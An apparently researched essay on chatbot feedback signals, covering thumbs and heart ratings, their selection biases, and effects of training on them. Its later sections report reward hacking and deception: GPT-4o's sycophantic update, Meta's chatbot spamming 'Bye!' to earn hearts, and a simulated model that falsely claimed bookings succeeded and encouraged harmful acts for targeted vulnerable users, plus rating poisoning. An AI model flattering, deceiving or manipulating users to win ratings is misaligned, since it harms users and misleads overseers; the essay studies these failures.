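Very few answers get a rating. The 60,000 cases scale up to about 600 million rated answers. Over the same year, daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, for a total of roughly half a trillion. By this rough estimate, users rated and then followed up on about one answer in a thousand.

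The sample leaves out everyone who rated a response and then left without sending another message, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that it may not be fully representative. This could bias the result in either direction, since people may leave because a good answer settled their question or because a bad one made them give up. But for thumbs-downs to outnumber thumbs-ups overall, people who clicked thumbs-up would have to be more than six times as likely to send another message as people who clicked thumbs-down. That seems very unlikely, so we can be fairly confident that most ratings on ChatGPT in that year were positive.

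Likes and dislikes were nearly even on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.76 million of its replies up to mid-November and found that users liked 2.26% and disliked 2.20%. The paper's text gives 2.6% for likes, but that figure matches only the ordinary conversations, which exclude those where users sent many offensive messages or tried to provoke the bot. The paper also reports a separate count of 51,338 likes and 55,798 dislikes, which would make 52% of the ratings negative.

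BlenderBot's users rated messages far more often than ChatGPT's, and nearly a third rated at least one. This is presumably because many had come to try out a research system rather than to get something done.

A more recent example is a public tool that uses AI to review research papers. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, or 2.5%. They gave 407 thumbs-ups and 283 thumbs-downs, so 41% of the votes were negative. A language model sorted the downvoted comments by likely reason and classified 38.5% as false alarms, where the tool had criticised something that was not a problem.

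Users of this tool could also mark a comment as resolved, and they did so 1,348 times, almost twice as often as they voted. Marking comments helps users track their own revisions, whereas voting mainly helps the developer. Resolving a comment shouldn't be read as a sign of satisfaction, since users resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down and only 24% of those they had voted up, perhaps because resolving a useless comment gets it out of the way.

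### What a 14% thumbs-down share can mean

Clear majorities of thumbs-ups, like ChatGPT's, don't show that the ratings are free of negative bias. If 14% of ratings are negative, the share of bad answers depends on which users click more readily:

| Who clicks more readily | Share of answers that were bad |
|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users, five times as readily | 3% |
| Dissatisfied users, three times as readily | 5% |
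| Neither | 14% |
| Satisfied users, three times as readily | 33% |
| Satisfied users, five times as readily | 45% |

The ratings make the chatbot look worse than it is in the first two rows and better than it is in the last two. A developer can't tell from the clicks alone which row is right. To find out, someone has to judge a sample of answers that includes unrated ones.

Xu and colleagues did this for BlenderBot. Three crowdworkers judged each reply in a sample, and the majority verdict was "good" for 83.1% of the replies. If users shared that view, they were dissatisfied with the other 16.9%. Users disliked 2.20% of all replies and liked 2.26%, so they would have clicked dislike on 13% of the replies that dissatisfied them and like on 2.7% of the replies that satisfied them. That would make dissatisfied users almost five times as likely to click.

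The ratio is less certain than this calculation suggests, because users and crowdworkers often disagreed. The crowdworkers considered about 49% of the disliked replies good (weighted by the number of replies in each category of dislike) and about 10% of the liked replies bad. If we classify every reply by the crowdworkers' judgment, users liked or disliked 6.8% of the bad replies and 3.3% of the good ones, so the ratio falls to about two.

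Either way, BlenderBot's users seem to have been more likely to rate replies they disliked. Likes and dislikes were evenly split, so the opposite could be true only if users disliked more than half of all replies, including those they didn't rate. This is the best evidence here for the second version of the claim, that ratings exaggerate the share of bad answers.

The same may not hold for ChatGPT, because BlenderBot 3 was a much weaker chatbot and its users may have clicked for different reasons. If ChatGPT's dissatisfied users were also two to five times as likely to click as satisfied ones, its thumbs-down share of 14% would mean that between 3% and 8% of answers were bad. No published study has checked this by having people judge ChatGPT's unrated answers.

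### Why remarks differ from clicks

Some of the evidence for a negative skew concerns what users write in their next message, a form of implicit feedback. People write remarks and click buttons for different reasons. Users can get a corrected answer by telling a chatbot that it used the wrong date format, but they get nothing they need by thanking it. Clicking thumbs-down doesn't correct the answer either, so a user who wants a better one has more reason to write than to click.

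*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes about 36,000 messages from 372 Google developers who regularly used a coding assistant, covering nine weeks in spring 2025. A language model classified the tone of every message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive. The same developers clicked a thumbs button on only about 200 answers, or 0.6%. The paper doesn't give the split between thumbs up and thumbs down, so the seven-to-one ratio in written messages doesn't show whether the ratings skewed negative.

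Nam and colleagues suggest that negative messages are more common because users have to clarify or refine a request to get a better answer. Conversations with a negative tone were longer, at around ten messages compared with six for positive ones, which fits this explanation. The ratio is uncertain because two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with only 75% of the model's "neutral" labels. Neutral messages were by far the largest group, so the model may have missed some praise or criticism.

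Liu, Zhang and Choi found a similar pattern in two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). WildChat comes from a service that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for the logs, and LMSYS comes from the website now called Arena. In the 109 conversations the researchers labelled by hand, users' later messages often contained negative feedback but rarely positive feedback.

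Much of the feedback counted as negative is mild. Rephrasing a request or asking for missing information counted as negative feedback, and one example given is a request to label the y-axis of a plot. Someone who writes that may be happy with the rest of the answer. Also, 75 of the conversations came from an earlier project that had only labelled messages containing feedback, so these conversations probably contain more feedback than usual.

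How much feedback researchers find depends heavily on what they count. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated search that found feedback in about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations, whereas Liu and colleagues found it in more than half of users' later messages.

Praise isn't always a sign of a good answer either. In the LMSYS chats, Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised a model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. Like a correction, such praise is meant to influence the next answer.

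OpenAI's study found more satisfaction than dissatisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of either in users' next messages. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024, and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was above seven for conversations about feelings, relationships and games, but only 2.7 for technical help. The difference between topics may explain part of the contrast with Google's programmers, but not all of it, since good interactions outnumbered bad ones in technical help too.

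However, the classifier was poor at detecting satisfaction. Its agreement with the majority of human annotators had a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators, who saw the users' messages but not the chatbot's answers, reached only 0.20 with each other. The classifier also used the label "bad" slightly less often than they did. Even after a thumbs-down, it was about as likely to detect satisfaction in the next message as dissatisfaction. OpenAI's ratios are therefore much weaker evidence than its count of clicks.

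The table gives the negative share among clicks or remarks that leaned one way or the other.

| Study | Signal | Negative share | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | Clicks | 14% | Only users who wrote again |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Clicks | 41% | Only 690 votes |
| Xu and colleagues, BlenderBot | Clicks | 49–52% | A research chatbot from 2022 |
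| Chatterji and colleagues, ChatGPT | Remarks | 20–25% | Classifier barely agrees with people |
| Nam and colleagues, Google | Remarks | About 88% | One company's programmers |
| Liu and colleagues, public chats | Remarks | Large majority | Few conversations, broad definition |

Negative remarks greatly outnumber positive ones in two of the three studies, but negative clicks make up at most about half of clicks on each of the three products. People who say that "feedback skews negative" may be generalising from remarks to clicks.

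### Who clicks, and why

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited them through social media, online forums and the research site Prolific, where they screened for chatbot use and asked about feedback. Most respondents had given feedback, and 76% had clicked a thumbs button. The survey therefore provides little evidence of how common clicking is, but it gives some idea of who clicks.

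More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. Frequent users of ChatGPT, especially daily users, were more likely to have clicked, though the association was weak. Age, gender and region made no significant difference. If frequent users click more, ratings will mostly come from people who like the product enough to keep using it. In the Google study, developers who stopped using the assistant had tended to write more negative messages before they left, although that correlation was weak too. People who leave stop rating responses, which makes later ratings look better.

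Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had added written comments why they sent feedback. The most common motive was to contribute to the development of AI, well ahead of reporting a bug or technical problem. Someone who wants to help has a reason to point out good answers as well as bad ones. But people who write comments are probably more committed than those who only click, and nearly all ChatGPT users in spring 2023 were early adopters.

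The survey also asked 78 people why they had not given feedback. The most common answer, from 27, was that they didn't know they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one person said they were dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing.

The ratio of 17 to one could arise because satisfied users stay silent and dissatisfied ones speak up, or because both groups clicked equally readily and about one user in 18 was dissatisfied. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know how satisfied the people who clicked were.

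Interviews by Sharma and colleagues cast doubt on the other half of the reasoning, that annoyed users complain. The researchers asked 16 people what they did when a chatbot conversation went wrong. Many rephrased or repeated the request, and some started a new chat, tried a different chatbot or finished the task themselves. One said they stopped giving feedback once the chatbot had got basic things wrong more than twice. Several of the five less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. The interviews show that dissatisfied users have several options that are more useful to them than a thumbs-down. But 16 people are too few to establish how often each reaction occurs, and "feedback" here included written corrections as well as clicks.

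The design of the buttons may also discourage negative ratings. BlenderBot asked for a reason after a thumbs-down, and by May 2024 ChatGPT also showed a list of categories after one. Users who have seen this extra step may not bother to rate the next bad response, but none of these studies measured the effect.

People may also rate generously. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed users about their chats, and a scoring model turned their answers into scores. Users' own ratings were much more lenient than those scores and only weakly correlated with them. The researchers had asked for these ratings, so they also came from people who would never click a button unprompted. The gap may partly reflect a harsh scoring model, but if users do rate generously, some mildly disappointing answers will get a thumbs-up.

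Users also can't complain about mistakes they don't notice. Nam and colleagues point out that someone may be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they don't understand. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed described checking answers with a "gut check" rather than line by line. Suppose 15% of answers contain an error and users notice a third of those errors. Only 5% of answers would then get a thumbs down, even if every user rated every answer.

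### What product reviews suggest

Online shops have a longer record of voluntary ratings, and theirs are mostly positive. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009) described many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. They attributed this to two kinds of selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would have hated a product rarely review it. Among buyers, those with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than those who found the product acceptable. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, also found that extreme views are over-represented and mostly positive.

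Both kinds of selection could affect chatbot ratings. People who expect little from ChatGPT don't use it, and people who find an answer adequate have little reason to click. The comparison with product reviews has limits, because a reviewer writes for other customers and usually judges a purchase once, while thumbs ratings go privately to the company and a user could give dozens in a day. A thumbs button also has no middle option, so users with moderate opinions have to choose up or down if they click at all.

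If people are more likely to rate answers they feel strongly about, bad answers can be overrepresented even when most ratings are positive. Suppose that of 10,000 answers, 3,000 delight the user, 6,000 are adequate and 1,000 are annoying. Delighted users click thumbs-up 3% of the time, annoyed users click thumbs-down 3% of the time, and the rest click thumbs-up 0.3% of the time. That produces 108 thumbs-ups and 30 thumbs-downs. About 78% of the ratings are positive, but the 22% that are negative are more than double the 10% of answers that were annoying.

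## What happens when a model is trained on users' ratings?

A bias in users' ratings does more harm in training than in a satisfaction report, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever makes people click, which on Meta's assistant included saying goodbye.

### Turning single clicks into a training signal

The Bradley–Terry loss needs two answers to the same prompt, but a click rates only one. A developer can instead train a classifier to estimate the probability p of a click from the conversation and the answer. Its loss is −log p if the user clicked and −log(1 − p) if not. The developer then uses p as the reward.

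Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public Anthropic comparison dataset, labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 if not, and trained a classifier on these answers. The classifier was only 3% less accurate than a standard reward model at picking the preferred answer in new pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. But the labels came from people who had compared both answers, so the test doesn't measure the bias that arises when users choose which answers to rate.

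Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only answers labelled good or bad, and they can come from unrelated prompts. For each answer it calculates

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model).

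The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers the model in training would give. The loss, in the form given in *SLIME* (2026), is

good answer: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

bad answer: λ_U · σ(β(r − z₀)).

Here β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for good and bad answers. If β is 1, z₀ is 0, and training has made an answer twice as probable as it was at the start, then r is 0.69 and σ(r) is 2/3. The loss is λ_D/3 if the user liked the answer and 2λ_U/3 if the user disliked it. Training reduces the loss by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable.

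Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. For KTO, they split the comparisons into separate good and bad examples. KTO still did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. This makes it attractive for thumbs ratings, where one kind of click may be much rarer than the other.

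### Why reweighting can't repair a biased choice

The two weights correct for unequal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but not for users being more likely to rate some kinds of answer than others.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 10,000 plain answers and 10,000 warm ones, and users are satisfied with 80% of each. Satisfied users click thumbs-up on 1% of the plain answers and 4% of the warm ones. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down on 2% of both kinds.

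| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who were satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Thumbs-ups | 80 | 320 |
| Thumbs-downs | 40 | 40 |
| Positive share of ratings | 67% | 89% |
| Positive share if each thumbs-down counts five times | 29% | 62% |

There are 400 thumbs-ups and 80 thumbs-downs, so the developer makes λ_U five times as large as λ_D. This balances the total weight of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, but warm answers still look much better than plain ones. Their ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs remains four times as high, because the weighting divides the ratio for both styles by five. Training will therefore make the chatbot warmer, although users were equally satisfied with both styles. To correct this, the developer would need different weights for plain and warm answers, and would have to know how satisfied the users who gave no rating were.

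### Meta trains a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users continuing to use the assistant. When the share of messages a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. This is only a correlation, and cheerful people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

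The researchers built a training set of one million conversations and raised the share with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. This gives the classifier more positive examples to learn from. It also multiplies the odds of a heart by the same factor, about 111, for every answer, so in principle it doesn't change which answers score highest. All the answers without a heart counted as negative, including those that pleased users who never give hearts.

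The classifier predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it often gave its highest scores to emotional farewells. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since users rarely give them hearts.

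Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but each gave hearts a different weight. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
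| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues write in their introduction that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but their figures show that both got worse. They describe the largest drop in helpfulness as 16%, which means little because the zero point of these scores is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference of 0.25 means that the helpfulness reward model predicts people would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. This is a modest loss, but the increase in hearts was also small.

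The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart to close a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Goodbyes and hearts appeared together in the data because the conversation was ending, but training rewarded the chatbot for the goodbye itself. In one conversation, the version trained most heavily on hearts answered a user who was typing gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they left this for future work.

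### Four biases in users' signals

Nie and colleagues found similar problems when they trained classifiers on users' behaviour towards Meta's AI characters. They tried five signals: hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues describe four biases that a chatbot could exploit:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. The classifier therefore prefers long answers to asking what the user meant.
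- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A classifier can predict clicks by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
- The user's mood in earlier turns affects the prediction too much, and the latest answer too little.

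Nie and colleagues decided that these classifiers were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept only those for thumbs-ups and continued chats, and used them to help rank samples for rejection sampling. In this method, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models score them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the best answer if its score is high enough. The classifiers influence which answers the chatbot imitates, but the training doesn't let the chatbot search for new ways to raise their scores. Nie and colleagues report that, after the twelfth version overfitted, this approach kept the new versions' win rates under 70%.

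Ranking samples isn't safe by itself, though. Han and colleagues also trained a model on the best of four answers, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model, and the goodbyes still appeared after about 10,000 steps. The weight given to users' clicks and the number of rounds probably matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

Cleaning up the reward model may not be enough either. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that emojis couldn't earn a reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

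### What thumbs ratings did to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it published more about the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together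 they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Adding a thumbs reward can lead training to encourage flattery even when the primary reward penalises it as much as before. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by one point and raises its thumbs reward by two. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs reward 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and training starts to encourage it.

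It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, but called this an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights or describes a test in which OpenAI removed only the thumbs reward. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The accounts also leave unclear what was new. In the first, OpenAI says it generally uses thumbs feedback to teach its models, but in the second it describes the thumbs reward as an addition made in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way. Nie and colleagues connect the episode with their finding that users click thumbs-up at the end of conversations, but OpenAI doesn't mention when users click.

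OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. Before a release, the company gives the new model to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers, and how much they use it. These users seemed to like the update. If users favour flattering answers, a flattering model will do well both in training and in such a test. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It has since promised to add one, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the user tests look good.

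### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many people saw it. A chatbot could instead learn to behave badly only with the people who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced this behavior in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with repeated rounds of KTO, using thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models.

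In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it told them about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, so it learned to do that. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, even though the starting model had been through safety training.

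When only 2% of the users in the second scenario rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to stop the behaviour. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

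The simulation may have made vulnerable users easier to spot than they are in real life, because the chatbot received background text hinting that they were gullible or overdependent on it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic. Later evidence from real users, in Meta's heart study and the GPT-4o update, supports a milder form of the same mechanism. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported that its chatbot had singled out vulnerable people, but neither described checking for this.

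### Learning from what users write

In their study of remarks in the WildChat and LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues also tested whether users' complaints, which can explain what was wrong with an answer, make good training data. They had GPT-4o-mini use the complaints to rewrite the answers, then fine-tuned two smaller models on the results. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen requests without seeing any remarks. Each training set had 20,000 conversations.

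They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, random requests | MT-Bench, complaints | WildBench, random requests | WildBench, complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
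| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four cases on the short questions but hurt in all four on the harder ones. Vicuna trained with complaints scored below the 26.0 it had reached on WildBench before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained on complaints may learn to guess unspoken wishes instead of following the instructions.

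Poor detection of the complaints may also have contributed. The researchers used a language model to find them. On conversations they had labelled by hand, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Liu and colleagues also tried KTO on the raw remarks, treating answers users praised as good and answers they complained about as bad. Mistral improved clearly with the WildChat data and only slightly with the LMSYS data. Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

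### Raters who want the model to misbehave

In both collections, Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, because users tended to praise a model for not refusing. This was one reason they concentrated on complaints. A developer who rewards praised answers without filtering them would reward some harmful ones.

Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They tried filtering out conversations that would teach the heart classifier to score refusals low, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the separate safety reward. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point.

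Williams and colleagues also list the risk of deliberate poisoning, in which users rate strategically to make a chatbot more harmful. None of these studies estimates how common it is, but because ratings are scarce, an attacker would need to add only a few. For example, if users rate one answer in a thousand, a topic with 50,000 answers a month gets about 50 ratings. An attacker who adds another 50 supplies half of the total. A limit on ratings per account would make this harder, although an attacker can open more accounts.

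### Weighting each rating by its propensity

If a developer knows how likely each user was to leave a rating, it can correct for the users who left none by weighting each rating by 1 divided by that probability. A thumbs-up from someone with a 1% chance of leaving a rating counts as 100, because it stands for that person and 99 similar users who didn't leave one.

In the example with plain and warm answers, this works perfectly:

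| | Plain answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted thumbs-ups | 80 × 100 = 8,000 | 320 × 25 = 8,000 |
| Weighted thumbs-downs | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
| Estimated satisfaction | 80% | 80% |

But the developer usually doesn't know the propensities. If it assumes that everyone clicks 2% of the time, every rating counts 50 times, and the estimates go back to the uncorrected 67% for plain answers and 89% for warm ones.

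The click logs aren't enough to work out the missing numbers or the share of answers that were bad. Weighting also magnifies accidents, since a mistaken click with a propensity of 0.1% counts as a thousand satisfied users. It also can't account for people who never click.

### Asking at random, and asking for a choice

A developer can learn how satisfied the users who don't rate answers are by surveying a random sample of all users. If 400 people reply about each kind of answer, the developer knows the share of satisfied users to within about four percentage points. It can then estimate the propensities and use them to weight the thumbs ratings. In the example, if the survey showed that 80% of the 10,000 plain answers satisfied their users, then 80 of about 8,000 satisfied users clicked thumbs-up, a propensity of 1%.

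Asking a random sample of users whether they are satisfied only works if most of them reply. If 30% reply and 85% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 25.5% to 95.5%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply are satisfied. If 90% reply, the range narrows to between 76.5% and 86.5%. The question therefore has to be quick to answer, and developers can't ask it often without annoying people. The opt-in "alpha" tests that OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o episode can't replace a random sample, because they attract users who are interested in giving feedback.

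Another option is to show a user two answers side by side and ask which is better. Both answers share the same user, topic and earlier conversation, so a classifier can't use any of these to predict the choice. This removes the varying ratios between uses and the influence of earlier turns, two of the biases Nie and colleagues found. It also largely removes the effect of timing, because the user sees both answers at once.

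Users asked to choose between two answers can still ignore the question, and those who choose may still prefer flattery. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures in its user tests, and those tests looked good before the GPT-4o update. Random surveys share this limitation, because even a perfect survey measures only users' satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with a flattering or wrong answer.

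### An unbiased reward model from clicks alone

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method that uses implicit feedback to estimate users' satisfaction together with their propensity to act on it. In the main example, the method assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are the kind of user who would copy a good answer in that situation. Someone asking for facts may copy a good answer into a document, while someone having a chat rarely copies anything.

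An answer that nobody copied may still have been good. ImplicitRM uses one model to estimate the probability that the user liked the answer and another to estimate the probability that they would act. Suppose these are 60% and 30%. The chance of a copy is then 18%, and the other 82% is made up of three cases:

| Case | Probability | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it, but would not act | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 51% |
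| Disliked it, though ready to act | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 15% |
| Disliked it and would not act | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 34% |

The method therefore treats this uncopied answer as 51% good and 49% bad, whereas a simple classifier, like the one Meta trained on hearts, treats it as entirely bad. ImplicitRM then updates both models using these shares, calculates new shares, and repeats.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three public datasets that already had judgements of each answer. They hid most of the judgements by simulating which users would give feedback, trained on the rest, and used R² to measure how well each method recovered the original labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

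| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Weight by 1/propensity | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Propensity weighting did worse than no correction on one dataset and only slightly better on the other two. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods were mostly designed for explicit ratings and still treated silence as dislike here. ImplicitRM had the highest R² of the 16 methods on each dataset, and its advantage was greatest when few satisfied users acted. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with its rewards scored 0.926 on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 0.838 for one trained with the simple classifier's rewards.

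These results came from simulated behaviour, so they don't show that the method works on a real product's logs. Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks to future work and assume that copying an answer always means approval, but someone might copy a bad answer to show a friend how bad it is.

The proof that the method is unbiased also depends on a demanding condition: the estimated shares in the three cases must be correct. A developer can't check this from the copies alone. A copy rate of 18% fits a 60% chance that users like an answer and a 30% chance of their copying an answer they like, but it fits equally well if the two percentages are swapped. If the swapped percentages are the true ones, only 15% of the uncopied answers were good, but the method has counted 51% of them as good. To find out which is right, the developer still has to ask some of the users who didn't copy anything.

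## What does poor feedback cost, and can AI feedback replace it?

Developers still pay people for judgements even when users rate responses for free, so they need to know what a judgement is worth. Price alone is a poor guide because wrong labels cancel out right ones. AI feedback is far cheaper than human labels, but buying more of it does less to cancel out its errors.

### Converting errors into dollars

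Suppose a share p of careful people would choose answer A, and accidents flip a share e of all labels at random. A then gets this share of the labels:

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½).

If e is 25%, a 60–40 split among careful people shows up as 55–45. A's lead is half as large, and it takes about four times as many labels to tell it from chance, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. In general, a developer needs roughly

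1 / (1 − 2e)²

labels to get the information in one error-free label. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives this factor for a variant of DPO, assuming that the developer knows how common the flips are.

| Error rate | Labels needed per error-free label | Cost at $3 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | $3.70 |
| 10% | 1.6 | $4.69 |
| 25% | 4 | $12.00 |
| 40% | 25 | $75.00 |

With these illustrative prices, if $3 labels have a 25% error rate, it costs $12 to get the equivalent of one error-free label. If $5 labels have a 10% error rate, it costs about $7.80, so the more expensive label is the better buy.

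The formula is an approximation for close calls. Errors do more damage on a pair where 95% of careful people would choose the same answer, because clean labels for that pair hardly vary. With a 10% error rate, measuring that 95% to the same precision takes about four times as many labels as it would with clean labels, not the 1.6 times the formula gives.

The formula also suggests how much care is worth paying for. If contractors earn $30 an hour and accuracy rises with time as in the earlier illustrative model, the costs are:

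| Minutes per comparison | Error rate | Pay per label | Pay per error-free equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | $0.50 | $6.22 |
| 4 | 13% | $2.00 | $3.69 |
| 6 | 7% | $3.00 | $4.01 |
| 12 | 1% | $6.00 | $6.23 |

A contractor who spends 12 minutes on a piece of feedback is as wasteful as one who spends one minute, and the best pace is around four minutes. At a piece rate of $3, however, only rushing raises the buyer's cost. The equivalent of one error-free piece of feedback then costs $37 from the one-minute contractor and $4 from the six-minute one.

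### Errors that more data can't remove

All of this assumes errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose careful people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, but a quarter of the labels come from contractors who don't read the answers. If those contractors choose at random, the shorter answer still gets 57.5% of the labels, and buying more labels makes its lead clearer.

If they always pick the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 45% of the labels. The longer answer then has a better than 80% chance of coming out ahead with 100 labels and a 99.9% chance with 1,000, so paying for ten times as many labels makes the wrong result more likely.

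*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an error of this kind that Anthropic found in an early dataset. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The researchers hadn't expected the workers to do much fact-checking. More labels from people who don't click the links would make the reward model score such answers even higher.

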